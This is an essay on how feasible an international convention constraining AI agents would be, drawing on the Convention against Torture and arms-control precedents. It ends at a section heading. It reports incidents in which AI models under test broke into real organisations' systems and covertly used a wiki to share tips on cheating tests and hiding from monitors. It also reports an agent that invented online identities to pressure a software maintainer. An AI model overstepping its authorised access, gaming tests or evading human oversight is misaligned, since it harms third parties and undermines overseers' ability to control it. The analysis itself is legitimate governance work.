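# International Conventions to Constrain AI Agents: Feasibility and Precedents from Human-Rights and Arms-Control Treaties

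## AI agents, treaties and the human-rights comparison

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that pursues a goal by planning and taking actions through tools, with little step-by-step human direction. A convention, or treaty, is a written agreement that binds the states that join it under international law. As of December 2026, no convention limits how much AI agents may do on their own or requires them to have specific safeguards. However, states have accepted binding rules on other conduct that some of them had reasons to continue, such as torture and the use of landmines. The history of those treaties gives some basis for judging what a convention on agents could achieve.

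### Agents, autonomy and guardrails

Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and waits for the next one, an AI agent breaks a goal into steps, opens a browser or runs code, looks at the result, and tries another route if the first one fails. Boulanin, Blanchard and Lopes da Silva, writing in 2025 for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), argued that agents are new because they can plan towards a high-level goal and can deal with digital services, physical infrastructure and other agents over long periods without human intervention. Their examples were modest, such as managing calendars and booking flights, but a year later agents in tests were moving through corporate networks.

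There is no agreed legal or technical definition of an AI agent. In *The International Security and Military Implications of Agentic AI*, Rickli and Knappe (2026) distinguish autonomy, the power to act and decide independently, from agency, the capacity to adapt and reach goals in complex environments with little supervision. They treat agency as a matter of degree that increases with the complexity of the environment and the goal, the independence of execution, and the system's adaptability. This complicates treaty drafting, because a legal rule either applies to a system or does not, and a property that comes in degrees has no natural threshold.

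When writing rules, it helps to break an agent's autonomy into things an inspector could check. One is how long the agent acts before a person looks at its work. Another is its permissions, meaning the accounts, money and machines it can use. A third is whether it can copy itself or start other agents, because switching off one program then may not end the activity. These can vary independently. An agent that reads a public archive for a week works unsupervised for a long time but has almost no permissions, and it could do far less damage than one that holds a company's bank credentials for a minute.

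A guardrail is any limit on what an agent can do, or any check on what it is doing. Developers train some guardrails into the model, such as a tendency to refuse harmful requests. Others are separate from the model. The SIPRI paper describes verification models that assess an agent's intended action before it happens, and monitoring systems with "circuit breakers" that call in a person once activity crosses a threshold.

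Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) describes an Australian man who asked his AI assistant to book a sold-out fitness class. The errand ended in what Axios called Australia's first known autonomous AI hack. The guardrails for a job like this are simple. The assistant may use only the functions that the gym's website offers to customers, and it must check with its owner when the class is full.

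### The incidents of July 2026

Larger failures of the same kind became public that summer. On 16 July Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, disclosed that it had detected an autonomous agent inside its systems. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, the company had reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. Five days later OpenAI (2026) identified its own models as the source. It had been testing their hacking ability with some safeguards deliberately reduced, and the models had entered Hugging Face's live systems to find the test answers. A week later OpenAI said the models had also used four accounts on four other services.

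OpenAI tightened the controls on its research systems, accepting that this would slow research, and withdrew the unreleased prototype involved. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that the company later paused some aspects of training for two weeks and announced new protocols. OpenAI also brought in outside researchers from METR and Redwood Research to examine the models' behaviour.

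OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which Anthropic published on 30 July, reports that its Claude models gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems, in incidents going back to April. In the most serious case, the model reached a database holding several hundred rows of real data. The first two organisations Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed the intrusions. One older model carried on after recognising that its target was real, whereas the newest one stopped. Anthropic considers this weak evidence that more advanced models behave better, and cautions that the three incidents are not a controlled comparison.

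The International Bar Association's *Artificial intelligence*, a September overview of the incidents, says Anthropic paused "training" in response. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a narrower pause. The company stopped outside hacking tests of unreleased models, briefly stopped internal ones, and suspended the riskier part of one kind of training for several weeks. It then added a monitor that blocks a suspect action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person, and it asked its testing partners to commit to a common set of precautions.

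Meta followed on 5 August. Its spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that a Meta model had behaved much like the other companies' models, and promised a full retrospective after the investigation. In mid-September the International Bar Association still described that investigation as under way. Also in September, Google became the fourth company when it confirmed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems during tests in May (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*).

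### Why harm across borders raises an international question

Taken alone, these breaches make a fairly weak case for an international rule. Anthropic did not disclose where the three organisations are. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all have their headquarters in California, so one American statute could have covered every developer involved. In a letter about the Meta incident, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) asked for something close to that: federal testing standards, containment requirements and disclosure obligations.

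*OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents spent about two months using DseWiki, a largely dormant programming wiki, as a private message board. Independent researchers counted more than 15,000 edits in which agents shared tips on cheating in tests and hiding from human monitors. When the site's moderators began deleting pages, one agent posted a way to reach a backup. The damage was slight, and no American law obliged OpenAI to tell anyone. By contrast, the European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents within 15 days, and the most serious within two days. The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report on the wiki, while a member of the US Congress complained that OpenAI had refused to answer when he and a colleague asked about similar cases. OpenAI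 has since published a framework for disclosing such incidents, described in *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* (Hürriyet Daily News), but the framework is a company pledge that no government can enforce as law.

The British case is more complicated because the operator was a government body, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models. In its *Incident Report* (2026), AISI disclosed that agents built on American models had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of one hacking test. One agent invented online identities and used them to press a volunteer software maintainer to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. The developers and the operator were in different countries, and the people targeted could have been anywhere. An American law on American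 laboratories might not have covered the test. Staff of the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit, argue in Just Security that states can hardly manage such cross-border harms at the national level alone.

### How a treaty comes to bind

States make treaties in stages, and most of the delay and dilution in international law happens between these stages. Governments spent nearly two decades negotiating the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, one of the main human-rights treaties, before the United Nations General Assembly adopted it in 1966. Adoption does not bind any state, but a state that then signs the treaty signals that it intends to join and must not defeat the treaty's purpose in the meantime. It becomes fully bound only when it ratifies the treaty by formally consenting to it, which usually requires domestic approval. In the United States, two-thirds of the senators present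 must consent. The United States signed the Covenant in 1977 and ratified it in 1992.

A state joining a treaty may enter reservations, which are declarations that it does not accept particular provisions. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which codifies these procedures, prohibits reservations incompatible with a treaty's object and purpose, but other parties can often do little more than protest. The United States reserved the right to execute people for crimes they committed as minors, which the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights forbids, and several European governments objected. A treaty enters into force when enough states have ratified it. The Covenant needed 35 ratifications and reached that number almost ten years after its adoption. Even once in force, a treaty binds only its parties, and many treaties let a party leave by giving notice.

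The last step is giving the treaty effect in national law. In some countries, such as the Netherlands, courts can apply certain treaty provisions directly, but in Britain a treaty does not change anyone's legal rights until Parliament passes an act. A state that fails to legislate still breaches international law, because it cannot use its own law as an excuse, but a company within its borders may have no new duty.

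A treaty on AI agents would depend almost entirely on how states implement it at home. Treaties place obligations on states, and a few also define crimes for which individual people can stand trial. Software has no legal personality, so it cannot ratify a treaty, pay compensation or appear before a court. A clause stating that "agents shall not copy themselves without authorisation" would therefore be a promise between states to prevent such copying. Each state would pass a law and give a regulator powers. The law would require developers, who make the models, and operators, who put agents to work, to build and maintain the necessary guardrails. The agents would run differently only once those guardrails were in place, and a weak law, an ill-equipped regulator or a careless operator could each make the clause ineffective. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes a shorter route, in which states deploy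 agents designed to comply with their treaties, but the obligations would still belong to the states.

### The human-rights comparison

Human-rights treaties are an attractive model for a convention on AI agents because the best of them have at their core a short list of things that no government may do to anyone. Some of these prohibitions hold even in an emergency, and the Convention against Torture allows no exception for war. The duties also do not depend on reciprocity. If one party to a trade agreement stops honouring it, the others may generally suspend their own obligations, but one government's use of torture never entitles another to use it. The Vienna Convention expressly bars states from responding to another party's breach by suspending treaty provisions that protect the human person. A committee of independent experts, known as a treaty body, reviews how states carry out each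 of the main treaties.

Applied to agents, the argument would be roughly that every government has reason to forbid a few kinds of behaviour whatever its rivals do: breaking into other people's systems, self-copying without permission, and operating in ways that a person cannot stop. A state that tolerates an unstoppable agent endangers its own population first, so it loses little by promising never to tolerate one, even before other states promise the same. With a short list of prohibitions, negotiators would also not need to agree on a definition of agency, because they could prohibit the outcomes and leave the engineering details to national regulators.

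Events in the summer of 2026 strengthened the case for independent review. OpenAI set the terms for the outside researchers who examined the Hugging Face breach. Nolan reported that the company limited their scope to roughly the week of the breach and gave them a few days in its offices. David Krueger of the University of Montreal told her that groups like METR depend on the company's goodwill for access and have to balance their scrutiny against keeping that goodwill. A treaty body would get its mandate from states, but it would still need a legal right to see company records, and human-rights committees work mostly from reports that governments write about themselves.

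Human-rights treaties chiefly protect people from states. A government that ratifies a ban on torture promises to control its own police, soldiers and jailers, whom it employs and can dismiss. Under a convention on AI agents, it would have to control technology built by private companies, which often understand that technology better than the government does. Fiona Phillips, a lawyer who leads an AI practice, described this to the International Bar Association as "an imbalance of power" between developers and the institutions responsible for safety. Human-rights law offers some precedent, since it also requires states to prevent some abuses by private parties. But a convention on agents would rely mainly on this kind of duty, which is harder to enforce than a ban on officials' own conduct.

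Competition is the more serious problem. Governments fear that rivals who keep using agents will overtake their economies, a fear they do not usually have when they give up torture. Rickli and Knappe describe commercial and military races to adopt agents amid growing geopolitical rivalry, and the Trump administration has called its predecessor's AI requirements barriers to innovation. Where a safeguard slows development, each state's willingness to require it will depend on whether others do the same, which is the kind of reciprocity that human-rights law excludes. Companies have the same worry. Anthropic wrote after the incidents that the world would benefit from a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing". Coordination and verification are the concerns of arms control, and governments spent part of 2026 discussing whether such a mechanism was possible.

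### What a convention could regulate

How far the human-rights model applies to AI agents depends on whether a convention regulates what agents do, how people deploy them, or which systems anyone may build. Proposals often mix these together.

Rules on conduct come closest to human-rights prohibitions. One example would be a duty on states to ensure that no agent enters a computer system without the owner's permission. Such a rule is easy to state and to defend in public, and it leaves companies free to build what they like, but evidence of violations is hard to get. Anthropic discovered its incidents only by searching its own logs, and two of the affected organisations might otherwise never have learned of theirs. The drafters would also have to decide whether anyone is excused when an agent acts on false information about its situation. Anthropic had told its models that they were in a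 simulation, and for much of the time they treated real targets as part of the exercise. Since the duty would fall on people and companies, probably nobody should be excused, and whoever set up the test should be responsible for its setup.

Deployment rules would govern how an agent runs: its permissions, its isolation from other systems, live monitoring, a person able to stop it, and a duty to report failures. The precautions that Anthropic now asks of its testing partners could almost serve as a first draft. They include no internet access by default, a check of the test environment before every evaluation, explicit instructions on what is out of bounds, and a monitor that ends a run when the agent goes out of bounds. An inspector can verify much of this before any harm occurs. The term "deployment" needs careful definition, because the breaches at all four companies happened in testing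 and a convention that covered only products on sale would have missed them. AISI similarly warned after its own incident that harm may come from capable agents in internal research or under privileged access.

Limits on which systems get built would be the most far-reaching. They might cap the capabilities of new models, or require a halt in training until developers meet some safety condition. OpenAI's two-week pause was a small, voluntary and unilateral version. Such limits could prevent failures that no monitor would catch, but they would also forbid some systems that might never have done any harm. They would be the hardest for competing states to accept, because a government that complied while a rival cheated could fall behind in a way that is hard to reverse. Before agreeing, it would want proof from inside the rival's data centres, a kind of proof that no human-rights treaty has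 had to supply.

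## The Convention against Torture and the record of human-rights treaties

The United Nations General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights on 10 December 1948. The declaration bans torture in one sentence, but it was not binding on states. Two treaties later gave its contents legal force: the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which repeats the ban, and the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights. The Assembly adopted both on 16 December 1966, and they entered into force between January and March 1976.

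Neither the declaration nor the covenants defined torture or set out what a state must do with a torturer. In December 1975 the Assembly adopted a separate declaration on torture, then asked its Commission on Human Rights to turn it into a treaty. In December 1983 the Assembly was still pressing the drafters to finish "as a matter of highest priority", according to the United Nations resolution that adopted the finished text. The Assembly adopted the United Nations' *Convention against Torture and Other Cruel, Inhuman or Degrading Treatment or Punishment* (1984) on 10 December 1984. The convention needed only 20 ratifications to enter into force, which it did on 26 June 1987. The United Nations' *Multilateral Treaties Deposited with the Secretary-General Close to Achieving Universal Participation* (2026) lists 176 parties to it as of 30 April 2026, compared with 175 for the civil and political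 covenant and 173 for the economic and social one.

The dedicated treaty against torture took effect 38 years after the first declaration and more than 11 years after the declaration on torture. If states declared in 2027 that nobody may run an AI agent that people cannot stop, a binding rule would take effect in the mid-2060s based on the longer interval, or in the late 2030s based on the shorter one. Treaties can take effect faster. The Convention on the Rights of the Child, which now has 196 parties, entered into force within ten months of its adoption in 1989, although drafting it had taken a decade.

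Experts can sometimes set out legal norms before governments do. Harold Koh, a former legal adviser to the US State Department, told a Harvard Law School audience that governments tend to accept legal norms once someone has declared them firmly. Koh belongs to a group of international lawyers who wrote their own statements of how existing law applies to cyber operations when official talks on the subject stalled. More than 100 specialists signed each statement, and the United Nations has quoted the group's work. The group plans to take up AI. Koh also said that states must agree on common principles before the law can hold them to account, and that agreement is getting harder to reach as authoritarian governments attack the foundations of human-rights law.

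### The ban and the criminal law behind it

Under article 1 of the Convention against Torture, an act is torture only if it intentionally causes severe physical or mental pain or suffering. It must also be done for a purpose such as extracting a confession, punishing or intimidating, or for a discriminatory reason. A public official must carry out the act, instigate it, consent to it or acquiesce in it.

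Suppose a convention on agents forbade them to break into computer systems. The severity test would become a threshold of access or damage, which negotiators could probably agree on. A test of human intent would be useless, because most of the breaches of 2026 were accidents. Drafters would instead have to ask whether the people running the agent had taken the precautions the law required. The official-involvement test would also exclude most agents, because private companies run them. Acquiescence could cover a government that knowingly lets a company continue, but a convention would need governments' broader duty to protect people from companies.

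The definition also excludes pain that arises only from "lawful sanctions". According to the encyclopedia entry *United Nations Convention against Torture*, the drafters gave no criteria for deciding which sanctions are lawful. A treaty on AI agents could easily create the same loophole by exempting "authorised" activity. If the British government's approval had counted as authorisation, the agents that pestered a volunteer software maintainer during AISI's tests would have broken no rule. The treaty should therefore require permission from the owner of any system or account that an agent enters.

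Article 2 rules out the usual government excuses for torture: war, the threat of war, political instability, any other public emergency, and a superior's order. The rule on orders would work well for AI agents, since an engineer told to skip a safety check could not use the instruction as a defence. The absolute ban is much harder to copy, because intelligence services routinely break into foreign computers and will want agents to help. A ban without exceptions is plausible only for things that governments do not want even in wartime, and the best candidate is an agent that its own operators cannot stop. Even that ban might meet resistance from armed forces that want software to keep working after an enemy cuts its communications.

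Article 4 of the convention obliges each party to make torture, attempted torture and complicity in torture crimes under national law, with penalties that reflect their gravity. Ireland's parliament, the Oireachtas, did this in the *Criminal Justice (United Nations Convention Against Torture) Act, 2000*, more than 15 years after the UN General Assembly adopted the treaty. This duty would transfer fairly well to a convention on AI agents, because the resulting offences apply to people. Most countries already punish hacking, and the 2001 Budapest Convention on Cybercrime requires its parties to do so, but only when the access is intentional. A convention on agents would need a further offence, roughly that of running a capable agent without the required controls. Prosecutors would then have to identify the responsible person in a chain of developer, operator and customer, whereas a torturer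 is usually present at the crime.

Articles 5 to 8 aim to ensure that torturers can be prosecuted wherever they go. A state must be able to try torture committed on its territory or by its nationals, as well as any suspect found there, wherever the crime took place. If it does not extradite the suspect, it must refer the case to its own prosecutors. The best-known use of these rules came in 1999, when Britain's highest court held that Chile's former dictator Augusto Pinochet could be extradited to Spain for torture allegedly committed after late 1988, by which time Britain had joined the convention. The British government later sent him home on health grounds.

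For agents, this machinery would help against an operator who runs a hacking agent from one country and then moves to another. It would do less about the large developers, because their staff mostly live in the country whose government is most inclined to protect them, and that government could meet its duty by referring the case to prosecutors who then decline to act. Article 9, which obliges parties to give one another all the evidence they hold, may be more useful in practice. When an agent built in one country harms someone in another, investigators in the victim's country need logs that the developer or the operator usually holds.

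Article 15 of the Convention against Torture forbids using a statement obtained by torture as evidence, except against the accused torturer, which removes part of the reason to torture. A treaty on AI agents could likewise forbid a company to keep, sell or train on anything its agents took without permission. Under such a rule, OpenAI could not have used any test scores that its models got with answers taken from Hugging Face. The rule would place almost no burden on a developer whose agents take only what they are permitted to take.

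### Reports, complaints and visits

The Committee against Torture, ten experts whom the parties elect for four-year terms, supervises the convention. Each state must report to it within a year of joining and every four years after that. The Committee sends comments on each report, and the state may reply. Campaign groups supply much of the information that governments leave out. The World Organisation Against Torture's guide, *Committee against Torture*, describes these groups as key to the success of country reviews and adds that denouncing torture before the Committee is high-risk in many countries.

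States could easily report on their laws and regulators for AI agents, but the Convention against Torture's four-year reporting interval would be far too long. In 2026, four companies' breaches became public within three months. A convention on agents would need rapid incident reports, like those the European Union already requires, and would keep periodic reviews for slower matters, such as whether a regulator has enough staff.

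Individuals can complain to the Committee only if their state has made a declaration under article 22 allowing it, and they must normally try the national courts first. This procedure depends on victims knowing what happened to them, as tortured detainees do. An organisation may never notice an agent's intrusion, so a similar procedure for complaints about agents would be nearly worthless unless developers had to notify those affected.

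The inquiry procedure in article 20 fits better. The Committee can act on reliable information from any source that torture is systematic, and can send members to investigate in confidence. An equivalent for agents would have let the researchers who studied the agents' edits on a German wiki give their findings to an international body. But a state can reject the inquiry procedure when it joins the convention, and a state that accepts it can still refuse a visit. States can also opt out of the clause that sends disputes to arbitration and then to the International Court of Justice, and any party can leave the treaty on a year's notice. These options explain much of the convention's near-universal membership. A convention on agents that offered them could attract a similar number of states, but the largest AI powers would probably use those options.

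A separate treaty, the Optional Protocol, provides for inspections. The Assembly adopted it in 2002, it entered into force on 22 June 2006, and more than 90 states have joined. It gives an international subcommittee the right to visit places of detention and requires each party to set up a national body that does the same. The Dutch government's official treaty record, *Optional Protocol to the Convention against Torture*, lists a 2017 declaration by Australia under article 24, which allows a party to postpone some of its duties. Australia's national government depended on state governments to keep its promise under the treaty. When the subcommittee visited in 2022, it suspended the visit because the authorities in New South Wales and Queensland had kept it out of some facilities.

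Inspectors of AI agents would most obviously visit laboratories and data centres, but they would learn much less by looking than prison inspectors, who can see the cells, examine injuries and talk to detainees in private. In a data centre they would see racks of machines and have to rely on logs that the company controls, a problem closer to that of inspecting weapons sites. The protocol's national bodies are a more promising model. Britain's AISI and its counterparts already employ people who know how to test models, and a treaty could give them a legal right of entry and a duty to publish. They would also need supervision, since AISI has had an incident itself.

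### Whether ratification changes conduct

The Convention against Torture has 176 parties, but many states have continued to torture after joining it. According to *Domestic Judicial Institutions and Human Rights Treaty Violations*, an average of 83% of states violated the convention each year between 1987 and 2004, and 42% did so systematically. The figures for democracies were only a little lower, at 77% and 30%. In the year they ratified the convention, 81% of states violated it. These figures show how common torture was, but not whether it would have been more common without the treaty.

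*Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* (Hathaway, 2002) uses data on 166 countries over nearly forty years, covering genocide, torture, fair trials, civil liberties and women's representation in parliament. For torture, researchers under Hathaway's direction read the US State Department's country reports for 1985 to 1998 and scored each country in each year from 1 (little or no torture) to 5 (widespread torture). Parties to the convention averaged 2.70, almost the same as the 2.76 average for other states. The difference was much larger between states that had agreed to let other states complain about them, which averaged 2.06, and the rest, which averaged 2.85.

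The larger gap may only reflect which governments accept complaints procedures. A government that rarely tortures risks little by inviting complaints, so it is more likely to accept them, and its good score is then associated with the treaty even though the treaty did not cause it. To reduce this selection effect, Hathaway compared each country's score with what its wealth, level of democracy, wars, population and previous score would predict. The advantage of the states that accepted complaints disappeared. For the convention as a whole, she found no reliable relationship between ratification and torture, except in a version without controls for each country's fixed characteristics, where ratification was associated with more torture. Full democracies that ratified did better than expected on some rights, such as women's representation, but worse on torture.

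Selection can also make a treaty look harmful if governments accused of torture ratify it to quiet their critics. Hathaway could not rule this out, but her own explanation was that governments give up little by ratifying, monitoring is weak, and they earn credit for the position they take whether or not they act on it, which reduces the pressure for real change. Her *Two Cheers for International Law* lists Algeria, China, Colombia, Mexico, Peru and Turkey among the parties with documented records of horrific abuse.

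*Reflections on Mobilizing for Human Rights* (Simmons 2012) describes a search by Simmons and Richard Nielsen for evidence that governments gain credit from others by ratifying human-rights treaties. Ratifying the torture convention or the civil and political covenant brought no detectable increase in aid, trade or foreign investment. The US State Department never remarked on a ratification in 3,625 daily briefings over 18 years, and 34,335 European Union briefings contained only faint recognition for joining the torture convention. These findings seriously weaken the claim that governments ratify for outside rewards, though some may still have hoped for rewards that never came.

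The scores also have a problem. Fariss (2014), in *Respect for Human Rights has Improved Over Time*, argues that the reports behind them became stricter as Amnesty International and the State Department gathered more information, reached more places and classed more acts as abuse. In 1999 the European Court of Human Rights said that treatment it had once called "inhuman and degrading" might in future count as torture. A country whose police behaved identically in 1985 and 2005 could therefore have received a worse score in 2005. Ratifications also accumulated over those years, so the stricter standard would make parties look worse.

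Fariss estimated each country's underlying level of repression from 1949 to 2010, covering 9,267 country-years. His statistical model lets the strictness of the annual reports change over time, and he anchored it with records of genocide and other mass killings, which their compilers revise as new evidence emerges. On these estimates, repression has declined, and parties to the torture convention treat people better than non-parties do. Fariss (2017), in *The Changing Standard of Accountability and the Positive Relationship between Human Rights*, found the same positive relationship for human-rights treaties more generally, across several ways of measuring it.

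David Cingranelli and Mikhail Filippov objected in 2018 that nearly all the improvement in Fariss's model came from the anchor, the data on mass killing. When they replaced the data on torture and other lesser abuses with random numbers, the model still showed the same improvement, because mass killing had become rarer. When they treated all the indicators similarly, the improvement vanished. Fariss rebutted them line by line, arguing that they had offered little evidence that standards stayed constant. Their objection matters for a treaty on torture, since a fall in massacres is weak evidence about what happens in police cells. But Fariss's account of stricter reporting is persuasive in itself, and it makes Hathaway's more alarming result, that ratification goes with more torture, hard to rely on.

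*Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, by Poirier and Hoffman, summarises the broadest study, a review of treaties of every kind that they and their colleagues published in 2022 in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences. The team searched 11 databases and sifted 24,096 records, as Poirier recounted for Democracy Without Borders, and found 224 quantitative evaluations. According to Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, 82 of these were good enough to combine statistically, and they covered 53 treaties. Only treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved their aims. Treaties on human rights, the environment, security, humanitarian crises and maritime matters had no measurable effect overall. Outside trade and finance, enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, was the only design feature that seemed to help, while complaints, oversight and transparency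 did not.

That is a problem for anyone who wants to copy the torture convention, whose international mechanisms consist almost entirely of complaints, oversight and transparency. The review has weaknesses, though. It converted very different results into z-statistics, which measure how far a finding is from zero relative to its uncertainty, so a small effect in a large dataset can outweigh a large effect in a small one. Human-rights evaluations that relied on the annual reports would also bring Fariss's measurement problem into the average. And the averages can hide treaties that work in some countries and fail in others, which is what happens according to the main theory of why human-rights treaties work.

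### Enforcement at home

Simmons's *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009) starts from the fact that no government has much interest in how another treats its citizens, so a treaty can change something only if the people it protects use it. Whether they do depends on what they could gain and on their chance of succeeding. People in a stable democracy can make demands safely but already have most of the rights in question, while people under a stable dictatorship would gain enormously but have little chance of success. Treaties should therefore have the largest effects in the countries in between, where the political system is in flux, and her statistics broadly support this. The book backs them with case studies, including campaigns against torture in Chile and Israel.

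Later evidence gives some support to parts of this mechanism. Simmons asked people in the United States and Colombia whether their country should obey limits on the psychological abuse of detainees even if that somewhat hampered intelligence gathering. Half of them, chosen at random, also read that the torture convention outlaws such abuse and that their country had ratified it. This information raised the share answering yes from 56% to 67% in the United States and from 37% to 50% in Colombia. The respondents were students, academics and people at international-relations conferences, who probably care more about treaties than most voters do. Simmons also cites Geoff Dancy and Kathryn Sikkink, who found that treaty commitments are associated with more human-rights cases in national courts, and earlier work by Sikkink and Hunjoon Kim that links such cases to better treatment.

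In *Human Rights in a Globalizing World*, Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui reach a more mixed conclusion, which they call a "paradox of empty promises". Governments often ratify as window dressing and sometimes behave worse afterwards, yet the growing legitimacy of human rights strengthens the campaigners who press them to improve. Human-rights treaties can therefore work without reciprocity, but only where courts are independent enough to rule against the government or campaigners can organise without going to prison. The treaties with the most consistent record, those on trade and finance, often rely on reciprocity or penalties.

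This theory suggests that a treaty on AI agents may have little effect in the two countries that matter most. China is a stable autocracy, where campaigners could not use a treaty against the government or a favoured company. The United States is a stable democracy, where human-rights treaties have added little because citizens already had most of the rights. But Americans do not yet have a general legal right to protection from unsupervised agents, so a treaty on agents would give them something new to demand.

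Several different groups would have a motive to enforce such a treaty. Businesses whose systems AI agents have entered have lawyers and money, which few torture victims have. Volunteers who maintain software and moderators of small websites have grievances but no money to pursue them. Independent researchers can find evidence, and employees of AI companies can see what outsiders cannot. The torture convention obliges states to protect complainants and witnesses against retaliation, and a treaty on agents should extend the same protection to employees who report a breach.

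Many people harmed by AI agents would live outside the country whose government had promised to control those agents. A torture victim is usually held by the government that promised not to torture, and the victim's relatives may be able to vote against that government or sue it. By contrast, a German or Australian harmed by an American company's agents would have no vote in the United States and no easy way to sue there. A convention could fix part of this by requiring each party to let foreign victims sue, with a right to compensation like the one in article 14 of the torture convention, and to let campaign groups bring cases when the damage to each victim is too small to justify a lawsuit.

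Campaigners would also face a kind of organised opposition that campaigners against torture seldom meet. Few voters believe they personally benefit from torture, but many people use AI agents at work or own shares in the companies that make them. A developer can tell a court or a parliament that a safeguard will cause it to lose the market to a foreign rival, and in some cases it will be right. Domestic pressure could probably sustain duties that cost a company little, such as notifying victims or deleting what an agent took, but would be much less likely to sustain a requirement to hold back a profitable product.

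## States' duties over the companies that build and run agents

Governments have some legal duties over what companies do with AI agents, even without a convention on agents. These duties come from general rules of international law, most of them older than the internet, on how states treat one another and how far they must control private activity on their territory. *AI Agents and Global Governance* (Dias, 2025), a brief for the Partnership on AI, applies these rules to agents. The Partnership lists weak enforcement, unclear liability and conflicting national laws as the remaining gaps.

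### Rules that already apply

Respect for sovereignty means, roughly, that one state may not interfere with another's territory or government functions without its consent. The narrower rule of non-intervention forbids coercing another state over matters it is entitled to decide for itself. According to Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally*, a summary of the brief, a state would break these rules by using agents to cause physical harm abroad or to interfere coercively in another country's democratic processes. The law also protects agents that do governmental work such as healthcare, so a state may not sabotage the software that runs another country's hospitals. But these rules bind only states, and an agent that enters a foreign network by accident would not breach the rule of non-intervention, which requires coercion.

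Due diligence is more useful against company agents, because it covers harm that a state failed to prevent. In 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, and more than 40 sailors died. The International Court of Justice never established who had laid the mines, but it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and had warned nobody. An earlier arbitration concerned a private company's smelter in Trail, British Columbia, whose fumes had damaged farms and forests in Washington state. The tribunal ordered Canada to pay compensation and set limits on the smelter's emissions. Canada had agreed in advance to let the tribunal decide.

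States disagree on whether the same duty of due diligence covers software. France and the Netherlands accept that it binds them in cyberspace. In 2015 the UN General Assembly endorsed a voluntary norm that states should not knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful acts through computer networks. The United States said in 2021 that it had not found the evidence in state practice to support a general duty of due diligence, and Britain took a similar view of cyberspace. That duty is the rule that would matter most, but the United States, which has authority over most of the leading developers, does not accept it.

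The two human-rights covenants add a duty to protect, under which a government must take reasonable steps to stop private parties from violating people's rights. An agent that leaks a medical file affects the right to privacy, and one that disables a hospital affects the rights to health and life. The committees that supervise the covenants have said the duty can extend to foreigners harmed by a company based in the state, but their interpretations do not bind governments. The United States has long maintained that the civil and political covenant does not apply outside its borders, and it never ratified the economic and social covenant, which contains the right to health. China never ratified the civil and political covenant, which contains the rights to life and privacy.

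### A hospital harmed from another country

Suppose a company in state A sells scheduling software to hospitals. The company sets an agent to look for faults in the software and leaves it running over a weekend with few restrictions. The agent finds a customer's password, enters the network of a public hospital in state B and corrupts the patient records. The hospital cancels surgeries for a week, and one patient dies while waiting for surgery.

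State B would find it very hard to show that the intrusion was state A's own act. Under articles that the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001, a state is responsible for the acts of its officials and agencies, of bodies that exercise governmental authority, and of private parties that act on its instructions or under its direction or control. A software company testing its own product fits none of these descriptions, even if the government funds it. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the Contra rebels in Nicaragua, but did not hold it responsible for their abuses because there was no proof that it controlled the operations in which the abuses happened.

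An agent's actions would be directly attributable to the state if a government body ran the agent, as Britain's AISI did in its tests. Just Security's summary treats agents' actions as not directly attributable to a state, which is too broad for that case. The 2001 articles make a state responsible even for officials who exceed their instructions, and it would be strange to excuse the state when its software does the same.

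If a company's agent caused the harm, state B would have to argue that state A failed to prevent it. State responsibility usually requires the harm to be foreseeable, and the Partnership on AI's staff doubt that harm from agents' unpredictable actions qualifies. Their objection is weaker now than it was in 2025. Nobody could have predicted which hospital the agent would enter, but a duty of care normally requires only that the general kind of harm be foreseeable. Since the breaches disclosed in July 2026, every government has had reason to know that agents under test sometimes break into other people's systems.

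It is harder to prove what state A knew about this particular company. A government that makes developers report incidents will learn which of them are careless, while one that does not require reports can claim it did not know. The Albanian case limits that excuse. The court inferred Albania's knowledge partly from how closely it watched its coast, though few governments watch data centres that closely.

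State A owed reasonable care, not a guarantee that no agent would ever do damage. If state A had required companies to isolate and monitor such tests, had inspected them, and this company broke the rules, it probably did enough, even though the hospital's losses are the same. If state A had no rules at all, state B has a better case, but state A can reply that no treaty specified which rules to make. State B's position is strongest if it called state A on the Saturday, while the agent was still running, and state A did nothing. The lawyers' group that includes Harold Koh addressed almost this situation in its 2020 statement on healthcare. It said that a state must take all feasible measures to stop a cyber operation from its territory if it knows or should know that the operation will harm hospitals abroad.

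Even if state B has a sound claim, it may have no court to bring it to. The International Court of Justice hears only cases to which both states have consented. The United States withdrew its general consent in the 1980s, and China has none in force. State B could suspend some of its own obligations towards state A as a countermeasure, or go to the Security Council, where the United States and China each have a veto. A court that did hear the case might still award nothing. In 2007 the International Court of Justice found that Serbia had failed in its duty to prevent the Srebrenica genocide, but it ordered no compensation because nobody had shown that Serbia's efforts would have averted the killing. State B would likewise have to show that better regulation in state A would have stopped the agent.

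The hospital would probably do better to sue the company. Courts in state B could take the case because the damage happened there, but a company with no assets in state B can ignore the judgment unless a court in state A agrees to enforce it. If the hospital sues in state A instead, it needs foreign lawyers, and the judge may decide that the trial should be held in state B. The patient's family could complain to the Human Rights Committee, which supervises the civil and political covenant, but only about a state that has accepted its complaints procedure, which neither the United States nor China has done.

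### Whether existing law is enough

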